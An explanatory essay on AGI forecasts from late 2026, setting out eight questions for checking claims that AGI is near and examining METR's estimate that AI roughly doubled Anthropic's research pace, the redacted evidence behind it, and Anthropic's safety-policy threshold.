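In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. All the update's authors held this view, though even the most bullish of them had earlier given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at practically everything before 2028. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

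The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many forecasters were only catching up with evidence they should have taken into account months earlier. Many changed their forecasts at the same time because of the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

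Some of the new warnings will be hard to score. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and adds that most people in AI safety think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away. Christiano gave a deadline but no probability, so if neither event happens by May 2027, he can fairly reply that events with a reasonable chance of happening often don't happen.

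Forecasts from outside this group are later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reported in early 2026 that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and models based on the growth of computing power put the central estimate in the 2030s. The researchers in AI Impacts' last survey said 2042. The gap between 2027 and 2042 is partly due to different definitions. The AI Futures Project's earliest date is for AI that replaces AI researchers, who work at computers, while AI Impacts asked about machines that beat people at every task, including physical work such as wiring a house. The gap is also partly due to timing, since the researchers answered before nearly all the mathematics results of the past two years.

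Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the forecasts of rapid upheaval for another reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect people and institutions to determine how fast it changes the world, because a hospital or a court has to reorganise its work before a better model makes much difference to it. The steady employment figures so far fit both their view and that of the AI Futures Project, which expects the greatest changes only after AI has taken over AI research. The two views will be easier to tell apart if AI that can do this arrives in 2027 and economists can see how long the rest of the economy takes to respond.

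## How to check a claim that AGI is near

Readers can find out at once what supports a claim that AGI is near, even if they have to wait years to learn whether it is right. These eight questions need no technical knowledge:

1. What did the person originally say?
2. What do they mean by AGI, and by what date do they expect it?
3. What has someone observed, and what does someone only expect?
4. Who ran the test, in what setup, with how many tries and whose money?
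5. Was the success typical or the best of many attempts?
6. How closely do the tasks resemble ordinary work?
7. Has anyone outside checked the result?
8. What result would have counted against the claim?

The quickest questions come first. Someone who looks for the original statement and finds that nobody made the claim can stop there.

### What the person claimed

Claims tend to grow as people repeat them, so it helps to find the original paper, post or recording, usually by searching for a phrase that the news article quotes. The headline of Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) suggested that a top mark on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, "might point to the first signs of AGI". Directly below it, the magazine reported that experts did not take the best score so far, 48.4% by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, as a sign that AGI had arrived. A year earlier,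 the exam's makers had written on the page for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) that high accuracy "would not alone suggest" AGI or the ability to do research independently.

If a speaker doesn't define AGI, nobody can show that the claim is wrong, because the speaker can choose a definition afterwards. Huang and Brockman, for example, meant quite different things by the term. When there is no definition, a reader can check whether the claim holds under two or three common ones. A claim also needs a date, because "soon" sets no deadline for judging it wrong. The most useful forecasts give a probability by a certain year, which lets other people measure the forecaster's accuracy.

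Many statements combine a measurement with a forecast, which makes the forecast sound better supported than it is. Readers can separate the two by marking the sentences that describe something that has happened. In 2025, METR published a study of the length of software tasks that AI could complete. Many people took it as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR had observed a trend in tests of software skills. Predicting AGI from that trend requires assuming that it will continue and that it holds for other kinds of work, and the measurements gave no evidence about the second assumption.

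### How good the test was

A company that tests its own model knows the model best, but it also decides which results to publish. Sponsors can matter too, as mathematicians found when Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had sponsored FrontierMath. The test setup can matter more than either. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort differed by about 36 points because of the setup alone. The computing cost is also worth checking, because an ability that costs thousands of dollars per puzzle is real but not yet much use to anyone.

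The number of tries affects what a score means. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked six physics benchmarks. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of the questions on every benchmark, counting a question as solved if any of four tries was right. The researchers consider the average over the four tries a better guide to reliability. A model that answered every question correctly on exactly one of four tries would score 100% by the first measure and 25% by the second.

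METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, show a similar gap. The model had an even chance of completing software tasks that would take a human expert 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For an 80% chance, the limit was about 27 minutes. That shorter time is more useful to an employer, though the longer one makes a better headline. But by the following April, the best models could do three-hour tasks 80% of the time, so later models may soon do reliably what a current model does only occasionally.

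Google researchers published a benchmark built around this gap in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. A sample in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of a question.

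If each model had always failed the same few questions, requiring consistency would have left its score at about 97%. The models must instead have been right on some tries and wrong on others, or failed when a question changed slightly. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only job might go better than the overall figure suggests.

Small error rates add up in long jobs. Suppose that a job has 20 steps, that a model gets each step right 97% of the time, and that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting the first two steps right is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%. For all 20 it is:

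0.97^20 ≈ 0.54

The model would finish only 54% of such jobs without a mistake. To finish 90% of them, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. Real jobs rarely fit this calculation exactly, because a model will do better if it corrects its mistakes and worse if it loses track of a long job. The calculation still explains how a model can seem almost perfect in a short conversation and fail at a day's work.

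Test tasks also usually come with clear instructions, all the necessary information and a definite right answer, whereas an employee may first have to find out what the customer wants. Second Thoughts reports that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. A reader can ask whether anyone is paid to do the task in the form the model was given. If not, the result may still be impressive, but it is weaker evidence about jobs.

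An outside check is most useful when the checker can repeat the work, as anyone with the right software can for a proof written in Lean. The next most useful check is from an expert who has read the evidence. A professor who has seen only the press release can tell a reporter whether the result would be important, but not whether it is correct. Sometimes one message to an expert is enough to check a claim, as it would have been before Weil posted about the Erdős problems.

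The last of the eight questions is the hardest to answer from a news article. If a speaker would have made the same claim whatever the test showed, the test is no evidence for the claim. The most convincing forecasters say in advance what would change their minds. Chollet did something like this when he forecast a low score for o3 on ARC-AGI-2, since a high score would have proved him wrong.

### Claims that AGI is far off

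Sceptical claims need the same checks. Someone who says that AI "can't reason" or is "decades away" from AGI should also define their terms and give a date. It matters which model the critic used, because a failure by a free or year-old version may not occur in a stronger or newer one. The number of tries also matters, because a single absurd answer, like a single brilliant one, may not be typical.

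A low score can also result from errors in the test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports mistakes in all six benchmarks, including wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions, and concludes that they substantially understated what the models could do. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. Someone who answered every question correctly would therefore have scored about 84% on the 99 questions.

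Humanity's Last Exam also excluded every question that the models of the time could answer. The models failed about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submitted questions, and experts reduced these to 2,500. At the launch in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score, 8.3%. That score showed that experts could still find thousands of questions that AI couldn't answer, but not that AI failed 92% of expert questions in general. According to the launch paper, models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best score was 48.4% six weeks after that deadline.

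Sceptics should also name in advance an achievement that would count against their view, and accept it as evidence if it comes. Others can't test the view of a critic who says of each new result that it was never a sign of intelligence.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Several forecasters then moved their dates for advanced AI earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about research and development, not AGI, and its main conclusions include no date for AGI. The comparison also covers only "well-specified tasks".

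News reports mostly got this right, but the summary above KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, a version of an Associated Press article, describes Anthropic as "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year". That is a claim about acceleration, whereas METR estimated speed. A car that has gone from 30 to 60 miles an hour is moving twice as fast, but it may no longer be accelerating. METR also thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration, but that is an expectation.

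The evidence for the estimate is mixed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language report, give these figures:

| Basis of the figure | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
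| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 |

Staff told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) similarly wrote that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

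That history gives some reassurance that METR is independent. It is a non-profit funded by donations and takes no fees from AI companies, although Anthropic gave it access and free use of its models. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the work and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic, which had invited them, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research is speeding up. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for the industry to slow down, and the same finding supports that call. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they probably didn't just find what they were looking for.

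Like most benchmarks, the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and METR acknowledges that it may overstate real improvement. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later pace look fast. On the other hand, METR's figure may be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

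Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes forecasts of how future models will score and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, but not the evidence itself. The three newest models behind the 1.9 figure were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so outsiders could not test them.

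Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious because publishing ways to speed up progress could increase the danger METR was investigating, but readers still have to trust METR.

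Mowshowitz thinks the redactions hint that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit it together.

A benchmark index that kept rising at its old pace would have counted against METR's estimate. One of the alternative analyses came close to that result, finding a pace 1.1 times the old one. Overall, the evidence makes some acceleration likely and a doubling plausible, but it covers only one company and doesn't establish the exact factor.

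### Anthropic's threshold

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. Unlike most claims about AGI, this one has a written definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. For the second, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

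Doubling here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. Even if accurate, the staff's twelvefold estimates therefore could not show whether progress has doubled.

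The decisive word in Anthropic's filing of 10 November is "expect". Anthropic wrote that it had based its decision on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on the performance of its existing models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, in the technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about where the company's research is going and the technical document is about a single model.

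It makes sense to let expectations count, because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after it has happened, and Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration in time. But Anthropic's decision may be a sound reason for more safety work without being new evidence that progress has doubled.

It is also unclear what would prove Anthropic wrong. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which models the company means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Anthropic withheld its forecasts from METR's public report too, so nobody outside the company can compare them with later results. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis, and a forecast with numbers and dates would make the claim much easier to test.

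An earlier statement by Anthropic shows why exact figures help. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, where Anthropic had also written that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. "Less than 2" was accurate for that indicator, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

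### From a faster pace to a date

Suppose that METR's estimate is exactly right and that AGI needed another four years of work at the old pace. (The four years are invented, since nobody knows the real number.) It is tempting to halve them, but that works only if everything that still has to happen goes twice as fast. If T is the time at the old pace, f the share of the work that speeds up and s the factor by which it does, and the parts follow one another, the new time is:

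T · (f/s + 1 − f)

If all the work doubles in speed, f is 1 and the four years become two. If only half of it does, that half takes one year instead of two, and the total is three. Even if that half became a hundred times as fast, the total would still be just over two years, because the other half would still take two. The slow half might be experiments that need weeks of computing, or trials with robots. If the two halves ran side by side and each took four years, speeding up only one would save no time.

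AI researchers face the same limit in their own work. A commenter on a 2026 post by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated that if a team spends half its time on work other than coding, and that work can't be sped up, even instant coding would at most double the team's output.

The four years' work could also take less than two years. If all of it went twice as fast for a year and four times as fast after that, it would take 18 months, with half done in the first year and the rest in the next six months. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident of its conclusion.

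Anyone who turns METR's estimate into a date for AGI needs at least three more numbers: how much work remains, how much of it will speed up, and how the pace will change. Mowshowitz writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. He thinks the situation is grim but allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.
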